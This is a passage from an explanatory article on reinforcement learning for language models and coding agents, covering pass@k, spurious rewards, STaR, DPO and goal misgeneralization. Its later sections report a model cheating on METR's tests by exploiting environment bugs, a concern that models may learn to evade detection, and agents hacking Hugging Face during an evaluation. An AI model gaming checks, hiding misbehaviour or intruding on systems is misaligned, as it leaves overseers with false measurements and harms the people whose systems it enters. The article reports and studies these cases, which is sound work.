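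Yue and colleagues suggest that RL for language models is limited in a way that RL for games such as Go is not. There are so many possible texts that RL needs to start from a pretrained model, but pretraining also makes the model write familiar kinds of reasoning. Its rare departures from these are usually nonsense, so they score zero.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can overstate what a base model can do, because an answer may be right by chance. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem. With that many attempts, a program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have about a 64% chance of guessing the answer to a given problem at least once. A model that varies its answers is more likely to guess correctly than one that repeats the same wrong answer, which would favour the base model.

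To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 very hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. It had also solved seven hard AIME problems. The researchers set one aside as ambiguous and found sound reasoning for five of the other six. For the RL model, they found sound reasoning for four out of six.

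Their standard for sound reasoning was fairly lenient. They print two solutions by the base model as examples of correct reasoning on AIME. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. It subtracts the second total from the first, so the errors cancel and the answer is right. The method in that last step was sound, but a model that made such slips at random would rarely reach the right answer despite them.

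Lucky guesses can't explain the whole result, because the same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. The AIME figures are less reliable, since they depend on a few problems and on how strictly one judges the reasoning.

Lucky guesses also earn reward during training. DeepSeek's data for R1 included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a pure guess would earn full marks 12.5% to 25% of the time. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines the reasoning that such rewards produce, in part by having a second model predict the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding only the outcome doesn't ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer, or that the model used it to reach the answer.

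### Longer training and easier problems first

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *ProRL*, also from 2025, reports that prolonged training uncovered strategies that the base model did not find even with extensive sampling.

Simply continuing a run isn't enough to keep a model improving. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another study of prolonged training, one model's score on programming problems dropped suddenly when the researchers extended its first run with the same settings. In other cases, progress stalled and the KL divergence from the reference model jumped. Training recovered after the researchers replaced the reference model with a copy of the current one and reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that tracks past updates. DeepSeek had also replaced R1-Zero's reference model regularly.

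Such resets let the model move much further from the base model than a single run with the same penalty would. If each round of training reached its optimum, it would multiply the weight of a right answer by e^(1/β), according to the formula for π* given earlier. Each round starts from the result of the previous one, so after n rounds the factor would be e^(n/β). An answer with a starting probability of exactly zero would still have probability zero.

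In practice, the obstacle for GRPO is that it has nothing to reinforce when the model never writes a correct answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning give no signal. The paper argues for a curriculum, which orders the problems to help the model solve those it could not solve at first.

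A hypothetical example shows why the order of problems could matter. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it makes 16 attempts each time the problem comes up in training, it will produce a correct answer about once in every 625 times. If practice on easier problems raised its success rate to 1%, it would produce one about once in every seven times, and RL could then improve that rate directly. Before this training, the base model had only a 2.5% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. Most researchers would have recorded the problem as unsolvable for the base model and later counted the solution as a new ability. The disagreement over whether RL adds ability is partly about how low a model's success rate must be before a problem counts as unsolvable for it.

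### Combining known skills

Another way to test for new ability is to teach a model separate skills and see whether RL helps it combine them. This avoids some of the problems with pass@k, because the researchers know which combinations the model has practised.

*OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on mathematical problems transferred little to problems that required combining skills or finding a new strategy. Models trained on two skills separately often solved more than 69% of the problems that used a single skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. The training did transfer when the two skills were closely related. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

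Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) reported more encouraging results in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each solution is a tree of smaller calculations, so they could track which structures the model had mastered. After RL, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than those in its training, and puzzles whose solutions had new structures. It learned balanced structures before long chains, and some lopsided structures remained difficult. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k doesn't capture this kind of progress.

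Some of the conflict may come from how much practice a model has had in combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught a model two kinds of short algebra problem, then used RL on chains of three to five problems in which each answer fed into the next. RL substantially improved performance on these chains if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL did not improve performance, even though the model could solve each problem alone. The paper cites a 2025 experiment with the opposite result, in which RL taught a model to combine skills it already had.

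The two outcomes in *Select and Improve* differ as one would expect from GRPO. A model that solves each part 90% of the time and can pass each result to the next part would complete a chain of five in 59% of attempts, giving GRPO many correct answers to reinforce. A model that has never passed a result from one part to the next may not complete any chains.

The largest measured gains come from *Composition-RL* (2026), which joins two existing problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. The researchers trained models on such pairs and tested them on chains of three. The table compares them with models that had RL on the original problems, and gives the average accuracy over eight attempts:

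| Model size | RL on single problems | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models clearly generalized from two problems to three. But the figures are averages, not pass@k, so they can't show whether the base models would occasionally have completed the same chains. The models trained on single problems could already complete many of these chains. The results fit *Select and Improve*, in that RL extended a skill the models already had in a weaker form.

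### Gains from meaningless rewards

A large rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model learned from the correct answers. Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards. One is a coin flip. Another gives 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. The third gives 1 for matching an incorrect answer that most of the model's attempts had produced. Under the coin flip, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero, so the reward contains no information about mathematics. Any lasting improvement must come from the base model or from side effects of the training method.

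The paper's explanation is contamination, meaning the model had seen the test questions in earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* gives the same explanation and traces how training with meaningless rewards activates memorized answers inside the network. It counts a question as leaked if the model's answer changed from wrong to right during training. This weakens its evidence, because the answer would also change if the model had learned to solve the question.

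*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation. Its researchers used data they believe did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training sources, and they argue that under random rewards, the clipping in the GRPO objective mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. This could raise accuracy without any information about which answers are correct, as lowering the temperature did in the earlier example of scattered mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the gain.

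These results matter for both sides of the dispute because so many of the experiments used Qwen models, though Yue and colleagues also included one from Meta's Llama family. They gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, and observed that the models often wrote badly formatted or meaningless text under those conditions. On MATH500, accuracy on one attempt more than doubled in the first 150 steps, and some of that gain may have come from learning to finish an answer properly. A fairer estimate of what models learn from rewards for correct answers would subtract the gain from a random reward and use problems written after the model's training data ended.

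### What this means for exceeding human data

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still treats it as debated whether RL adds new abilities. It compares several explanations by intervening on one RL model's base model as that base model works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle gives the result as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". On that account, the base model can do most of the reasoning, and RL changes some choices along the way. This would explain why the two models' solutions look so similar and how a small change could decide whether a long solution succeeds. However, the result comes from a single RL model.

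The evidence supports Levine's view that prediction doesn't favour success. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the base model solved 69% of the test problems within 256 attempts but only 10% on a given attempt. Its training on prediction hadn't favoured the right answers, and a user without an answer key couldn't have picked them out. RL training with the key more than doubled the accuracy of a single attempt. Making answers the model could already produce more likely counts as planning in Levine's broad sense, which doesn't require the actions to be new.

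His stronger claim, that RL is the only way to exceed human behaviour, fares less well. A developer with an answer checker can let the base model make 256 attempts and keep one that passes, which is best-of-n selection and needs no RL. (Levine would count it as planning at the time of use.)

A model can also learn what RL has found by imitating text from a model trained with RL. In R1's third stage, DeepSeek trained the base model on next-token prediction using such text, keeping only reasoning that reached the right answer. The resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%. Yue and colleagues found that a small Qwen model trained to imitate R1's reasoning scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts they tried, which the RL models did not. Next-token training was enough once this text existed, but human writing alone had not included reasoning in that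 form.

R1 did better than 96.3% of participants on the programming site Codeforces and better than the average AIME competitor. These scores don't show that it surpassed the best human work in its base model's training data, which included solutions by experts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, people with doctorates and access to the web still did better than R1.

### Tasks without an answer key

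*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists other results that a program can check, including whether a plan meets its constraints, whether a proof is valid, and how well a design does in a simulator. A task may need adjusting before a program can check it. DeepSeek left ordinary written proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine. It used problems that end in a number, an expression or an equation, so a model trained this way gets no direct reward for writing proofs.

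Most writing, advice and conversation can't be checked against a correct answer. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts readers' subjective preferences with the clear answers available in mathematics and code. DeepSeek tried three substitutes for such a check when training R1.

Some questions have a reference answer that a simple rule can't compare with the model's answer, for example because the wording differs. For these, DeepSeek used its V3 language model as a judge. It gave V3 the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and asked whether the new answer was correct. DeepSeek then used these judgments to choose examples for fine-tuning.

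For requests with no reference answer, DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model mentioned above. V3 compared each pair of replies four times, in varying order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs whose scores clearly differed. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 replies labeled safe or unsafe. These rewards were vulnerable to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured. When DeepSeek trained too long on the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces problems. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

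The third substitute was supervised fine-tuning. About 200,000 of the examples in R1's third stage covered writing, factual questions, translation and other non-reasoning tasks. DeepSeek says that where it had no reliable reward, it had people create supervised data and ran RL for only hundreds of steps. It considers large-scale RL on tasks such as writing to be unsolved, because no known reward for them stays reliable under that much training.

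## Task goals without reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning without task goals

Most of the cases so far use RL to pursue success and next-token training to imitate text. Developers don't have to pair them this way, because the training method is separate from the target it works toward. All four combinations exist:

| | Target: success at a task | Target: likely text |
|---|---|---|
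| Supervised learning | Fine-tuning on attempts that worked | Ordinary next-token prediction |
| RL | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement Pre-Training |

### Training on the attempts that worked

The simplest supervised way to give a model a task goal is filtered fine-tuning. A developer collects attempts, discards those that scored badly and trains on the rest with the same next-token loss used in pretraining. The goal affects training only through the choice of which attempts to keep. The ILQL experiments filtered human text, but a model can also write the attempts.

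In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this approach to teach reasoning to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They had many questions with known answers but almost no written reasoning, so they prompted the model with about ten worked examples to get it to reason before answering each question. They kept the reasoning that led to right answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to generate the next set of reasoning.

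This loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because it learns nothing from the ones it gets wrong. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on this reasoning with the hint removed, as if the model had found it unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning to give answers directly. STaR scored 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large. On school-level word problems, GPT-J scored 5.8% with direct fine-tuning and 10.7% with STaR.

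The filter lets lucky guesses through, as R1's reward did. When the researchers used a higher temperature to collect more right answers, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that STaR often makes models much less well calibrated as it improves their accuracy. This is probably because every example that passes the filter ends in a right answer, so the training data contains no examples of misplaced confidence.

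### How close filtering comes to RL

The policy gradient for right-or-wrong rewards is next-token training on the model's own right answers, so Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to that gradient. STaR differs by taking many training steps on each batch of attempts and using the model's most probable attempt instead of random samples. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) counts STaR as an RL algorithm, alongside GRPO.

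Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, extend the claim to curated data in general. The argument rests on a lower bound. Suppose a policy π₀ produced the recorded attempts. The expected reward of a new policy π is the average of R·π/π₀ over those attempts, and z ≥ 1 + log z for every positive number z, so

E_π[R] ≥ E_π₀[R·(1 + log(π/π₀))]

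Training can change only one term on the right-hand side, the average of R·log π. When R is 1 or 0, this term is the log-probability of the successful attempts, which filtered fine-tuning raises.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from π₀. If 20% of the recorded answers to a question are right, the expected reward and the bound both start at 0.2. A policy that gives only the right answers, in their original proportions, has an expected reward of 1, but the bound guarantees only 0.2 × (1 + log 5) ≈ 0.52.

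The right policy can still maximize a loose bound. In this example, the right-hand side is highest for exactly the policy that gives only the right answers, which is also the policy that π* approaches as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. A network that could fit unlimited filtered examples perfectly would therefore learn the policy that RL is meant to produce. When the network can't fit them perfectly, the two methods can produce different policies, because the bound and the true reward may rank imperfect policies differently.

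Qin and Springenberg weight each example by π/π₀ to tighten the bound. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) disputes how much this helps. In one comparison on mathematics tests, the weighting raised the average score only from 30.28 to 31.86, and it did worse than plain fine-tuning for some models and tests.

*On the Generalization of SFT* identifies a different flaw in fine-tuning. The next-token gradient for an example y is the same as the policy gradient for a reward of 1/π(y), given whenever the model produces y. An example with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a reward of 100, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 2. The paper proposes weighting each token by the model's probability for it. This cancels the imbalance, but the model then learns less from tokens it gives a low probability. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes a third method and finds that it beats Qin and Springenberg's.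 These comparisons all come from developers of competing methods, so they don't settle which correction is best.

### Asking for a high score

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) kept failed attempts in the training data and labelled each step of every attempt with the total reward that came afterwards. They trained a GPT-style network to predict the next action from these totals, the situations and the earlier actions. To use the network, they entered a high total reward as the target and, after each action, subtracted the reward just earned.

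In one demonstration, the network learned from random walks on a graph, where each step lowered the score by one until the walk reached a goal. When the researchers requested the highest possible score from each node, the network produced shortest paths, although none of the walks in the data had been generated to find them.

Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on simulated walking and running robots, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-Learning, the pessimistic method described earlier, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation averaged 46.4. The results on four Atari games were more mixed. Decision Transformer had the best average on Breakout but scored 15.4 on Qbert, where Conservative Q-Learning scored 104.2. Chen and colleagues also found that imitating only the best part of the data could match or beat offline RL methods when data were plentiful, but choosing how much to keep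 required trying out the resulting policies.

Requesting a high total uses the same calculation as prompting the support firm's model for conversations that ended well. That prompt did much worse than the best policy because every opening message sometimes led to success, so the prompt ruled none of them out. On the random walks, only the right moves lead to the highest total, so requesting it excludes all other moves.

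*Deep Reinforcement Learning* identifies difficulty combining parts of different attempts as the method's central limitation. The method labels each step with the result of the attempt it came from, so it would mostly label the friendly technician's small talk before hard problems as leading to failure.

### Learning directly from comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on comparisons between replies, as InstructGPT did, but without a separate reward model or new samples during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the formula for π* given earlier and solve it for the reward:

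R(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up terms for every possible reply, but it is the same for all replies to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

−log σ(β·log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β·log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)))

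where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the rewards.

Suppose people prefer one reply to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. At β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's by e² ≈ 7.4. RL with an accurate reward model and the same KL penalty would have the same optimum.

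Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. In a motivating example that resembles Levine's complaint about prediction, they want a model to recognize a misconception that half of people hold, but not to state it as true half the time.

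DPO usually trains on comparisons between replies that the starting model wrote. If training makes a new kind of reply common, the data may contain no comparisons involving it. RL would generate and score such replies, though the reward model might score them inaccurately.

### Choosing among several answers

A developer can pursue a goal without training the model by using best-of-n selection, which samples several answers and keeps the one a checker picks. If the model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the checker is reliable, eight independent attempts produce a right answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The 20% has to be the success rate on that problem, because an average across problems can be misleading. A model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others also averages 20%, but extra attempts don't help it.

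Suppose instead that the checker also accepts one in ten wrong answers. Then only 71% of the answers it accepts are right, however many attempts the model makes. If the developer uses the first accepted answer, eight attempts give a right answer 66% of the time. Selection also multiplies the computation needed for every answer when people use the model, whereas STaR and RL need the extra attempts only during training.

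### Rewards for predicting text

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT; Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used RL for the opposite purpose, to make a model better at prediction. The model reasons in writing before it predicts how a text continues. Its reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text exactly and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares eight attempts at each position. Because predictions are checked against the text itself, any document can in principle serve as training material.

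The researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. They trained it on competition mathematics, skipping the tokens that were easy to guess. On the hardest tokens in a test set, the trained model was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the starting model when it predicted without reasoning. When the starting model reasoned first, it got only 1.4% of these tokens right, so its existing way of reasoning was of little use for this task.

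After further RL on questions with known answers, the RPT model scored 58.3% and the starting model 52.7%. A third model, which had ordinary next-token training on the same text before this RL, scored 13.0%. The comparison with the third model is weak, since its score had collapsed before the RL began, presumably because the plain text disrupted the reasoning it had learned from R1. RPT also used more computation on the same text, because writing eight chains of reasoning takes far more computation than making one prediction.

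Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, did compare the two kinds of training at equal computation. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, rewards a thought c for how much it helps to predict the actual next token w:

reward(c) = log p(w | context, c) − log p̄(w | context)

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. The reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69 if a thought raises the probability of the actual token from 0.2 to 0.4, and −0.69 if it lowers the probability to 0.1. On average, the reward equals the reduction in next-token loss from thinking.

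RPT's reward favours naming the most probable token every time, as in the earlier example of a model that always answers "yes". RLP's reward favours thoughts that lead to accurate probabilities. But Dong and colleagues chose RPT's all-or-nothing reward because, in their account, an earlier method that rewarded helpful thoughts could be hacked by a model that repeated the target token in its reasoning.

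The equal-computation test used a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. RLP writes so much reasoning that next-token training could process 35 times as much text for the same cost. The scores are averages over mathematics and science tests:

| Further training | Text used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.2% |
| Next-token prediction, same text | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Next-token prediction, same computation | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
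| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran RPT on this base model. RPT averaged 35.7% and RLP averaged 42.9% when both received rewards for the same number of tokens.

RLP's lead shrank after later training. On a model with 12 billion parameters, RLP raised the average score from 42.8% to 61.3%. After both versions had the same supervised fine-tuning and RL for correct answers, the model with RLP scored 68.1% and the one without it scored 65.3%. Most of the early lead therefore came from something the model also learned in the later stages, perhaps the habit of reasoning before answering.

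RPT and RLP reward a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If a web page claims that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, the model is rewarded for reasoning its way to "seven". The reasoning learned this way still carries over to mathematics tests.

### What RL itself contributes

If supervised learning can train a model to succeed at tasks and RL can train one to predict text, RL's distinct contribution must come from how it trains the model. RL may contribute by letting a model practise recovering from its own mistakes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai, Levine and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at equal computation.

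In their card game, the model combined four cards to make 24. It trained with the jack, queen and king all worth 10, and the test made them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trained on compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Both tasks had a version in text and one with images. Chu and colleagues started SFT and RL from the same model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, per game for the cards and per step for navigation:

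| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall to 1.3% suggests that the model kept giving compass directions after the rules changed. SFT lost much more on navigation than RL gained on the card game, so the contrast in the paper's title reflects SFT's poor performance more than RL's improvement.

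During RL, a program checked each answer and reported any errors to the model, which could then try again. With up to ten checks, RL improved accuracy under the new card rule by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points with a single check and the same amount of computation. This is good evidence that practice on its own mistakes helped the model. But RL failed when it started from the base model, because that model's rambling answers contained nothing to reward. It also failed when it started from a model that had received too much supervised fine-tuning on one rule.

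Later work attributes much of the gap to the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better but proposes closing the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also cites evidence that small models trained on a stronger model's outputs can reason better than models trained with RL. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize better than RL when it has a carefully mixed dataset and the same budget of generated attempts. It attributes this result to better coverage of rarely used ways of solving a problem. With that many generated attempts, SFT is closer to STaR than to copying a fixed set of demonstrations, so the result is stronger evidence against the claim in Chu and colleagues' title than against the value of sampling and checking.

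RL also learns from failures, which STaR throws away. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that filtered fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard RL, particularly in reasoning. Supervised methods can use failures too. DPO, for example, learns from the less preferred replies. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, which uses STaR's wrong solutions to help train a verifier that checks new solutions, with accuracy gains of 4% to 17% on code and mathematics.

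Exploration is possible without RL. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists the ability to go beyond human examples among RL's advantages over SFT, but this ability comes from generating new attempts and checking them, which STaR also does. When STaR learned addition without hints, it generally did poorly on numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. Each round made new successes possible in the next. RL builds on earlier successes in the same way, with smaller and more frequent updates.

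None of this explains why RL should do better than DPO when both learn from the same comparisons, since a reward model can't add information that the comparisons lack. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) finds the most support for an explanation that applies when judging an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is easier than solving it. A reward model can learn a simple check from relatively few comparisons, and RL then considers only policies that are best according to some simple check. DPO has to search among all the policies the network can represent, so it needs more data. If this is right, RL should have less of an advantage on questions such as a stranger's birthday, where judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

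## Software agents rewarded for passing tests, and the goals they learn

A fix to a program is usually easier to check than to write, because a developer can run the program's tests. DeepSeek used tests to reward R1-Zero for writing short, self-contained programs. Software agents do larger jobs, searching a project's files, editing them and running commands, often for dozens of steps. Developers can train these agents with a single reward at the end that depends on whether the tests pass.

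### Training an agent on real projects

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) documents every stage of training such an agent. Each task gives the agent a project's code and an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. The agent can run commands, edit files and submit its work. It sees the output of each action before choosing the next, for up to 150 turns.

A program then runs tests on the changed code. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass after the change, which shows whether it broke something else. The basic reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Training this way requires a working copy of each project with the right software installed, and the researchers used about 13,000 prepared environments.

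The researchers started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which solved fewer than 10% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. Two stronger models first attempted each training issue between three and twelve times. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller model on the successful attempts at issues that the stronger models solved only some of the time. They trained it to predict the stronger models' reasoning and actions, but not the output of their commands, such as what a test would print.

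RL followed fine-tuning. At each step, the model made four attempts at each of 32 issues, and a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty compared each attempt's reward with the average of the other three. Fine-tuning had raised the model's score to 57.8%, and RL raised it to 61.4%. RL also raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 27.6% to 33.4%.

Most of the larger model's improvement therefore came from imitating successful attempts. RL added 3.6 percentage points, or 18 of the 500 issues. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so this gain is modest, although the smaller model improved too. Choosing among several attempts helped more. The score rose to 70.8% when the RL model made eight attempts at each issue and another model picked one by predicting the test results. At least one of the eight attempts was right for 76.2% of the issues.

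### Teaching the agent to stop

Under the simple reward, about a fifth of the attempts early in RL earned nothing because the agent ran out of turns or tokens before submitting anything. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. Song and colleagues tested the unsubmitted code and found that 24.3% of these attempts had already fixed the issue, but the agent had kept writing and revising its own tests instead of submitting.

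Under a revised rule, the environment submits the code when the budget runs out, and a working fix submitted this way earns 0.5. Suppose one of four attempts submits a working fix, one has a working fix but never submits it, and two fail. Under the original rule, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other three, so the unsubmitted fix gets −0.33, the same as the failures, and training makes it less probable. Under the new rule, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +0.83, +0.17, −0.5 and −0.5. Training now makes both working fixes more probable, with a larger increase for the one the agent submitted itself.

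The researchers also blocked commands that could have shown the agent the known solution. An agent that copied the solution would earn the full reward without learning to repair anything. Even with those commands blocked, an agent can still earn the full reward for a change that passes every test but is hard to maintain or fails in a case that nobody wrote a test for.

### A reward for resembling the human fix

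Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, had trained a model on real software issues a year earlier without running any code, because they thought running real projects during training would take too many resources, and few suitable environments existed. Their model, based on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, received an issue and the full text of the relevant files. It reasoned in writing and proposed a change in a single reply, with no tools. The reward was the similarity, from 0 to 1, between its change and the one human programmers had adopted, or −1 if the reply was in the wrong format.

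Similarity to the human fix is a poor measure of whether code works. If the fix is 100 characters long and the model gets one character wrong, the similarity is 0.99, even when that character makes the program fail. A correct fix written differently could score far lower. This reward is closer to *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, which used RL to match text, than to a reward for passing tests.

The trained model still solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and Wei and colleagues report that it did significantly better than the Llama model it started from. Human fixes usually work, so making a change more like one often brings it closer to working. The 41.0% also depended on tests run after training, which the researchers used to help choose among 500 generated changes for each issue. The model also improved on tasks outside its training, including mathematics, while a version trained by supervised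 fine-tuning got worse on average.

### Three estimates of one model's ability

A model's ability can be hard to measure when it can pass a check without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

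Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
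| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The same attempts can give different time horizons depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is shorter than these tasks. If the cheating attempts are discarded, its success rate is 50% and its time horizon equals the tasks' length. If cheating counts as success, its success rate is 70% and its time horizon is longer than the tasks.

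METR considers none of its three estimates robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave an estimate far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research.

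These results don't show what caused the cheating. METR tested finished models and did not study the rewards used to train them, and it believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats. A history of rewards for passing checks would be one explanation. METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more if a future model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

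In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scoring program rather than steal answers.

### The coin at the end of the level

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that scores exactly what the designers want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, the only reward in the game.

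The researchers trained a network with PPO on many levels, always with the coin at the far right. They then moved the coin to random places. The network still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going to the end had always earned the same reward as going to the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct, and an agent that followed it exactly would have collected the coin.

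When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method by which an agent learned to seek the coin after further training, without rewards, on levels where the coin had been moved.

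This remedy is harder to apply to software agents. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin during training taught the agent to pursue it. If a software agent is rewarded for passing the tests, then adding tasks in which passing the tests differs from making the intended repair would teach it to pursue passing the tests. Developers would first need a better way to check the repair.

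### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal

In some of the other experiments, it was less clear which goal was correct. In one, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of cases. This is a failure only if the designers cared about the shape, and the training reward was equally consistent with caring about the colour.

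In another experiment, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal, not just as a means to the reward.

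To define when a system is pursuing a goal at all, the researchers compare two explanations for its path τ through the environment:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R)·η(R)

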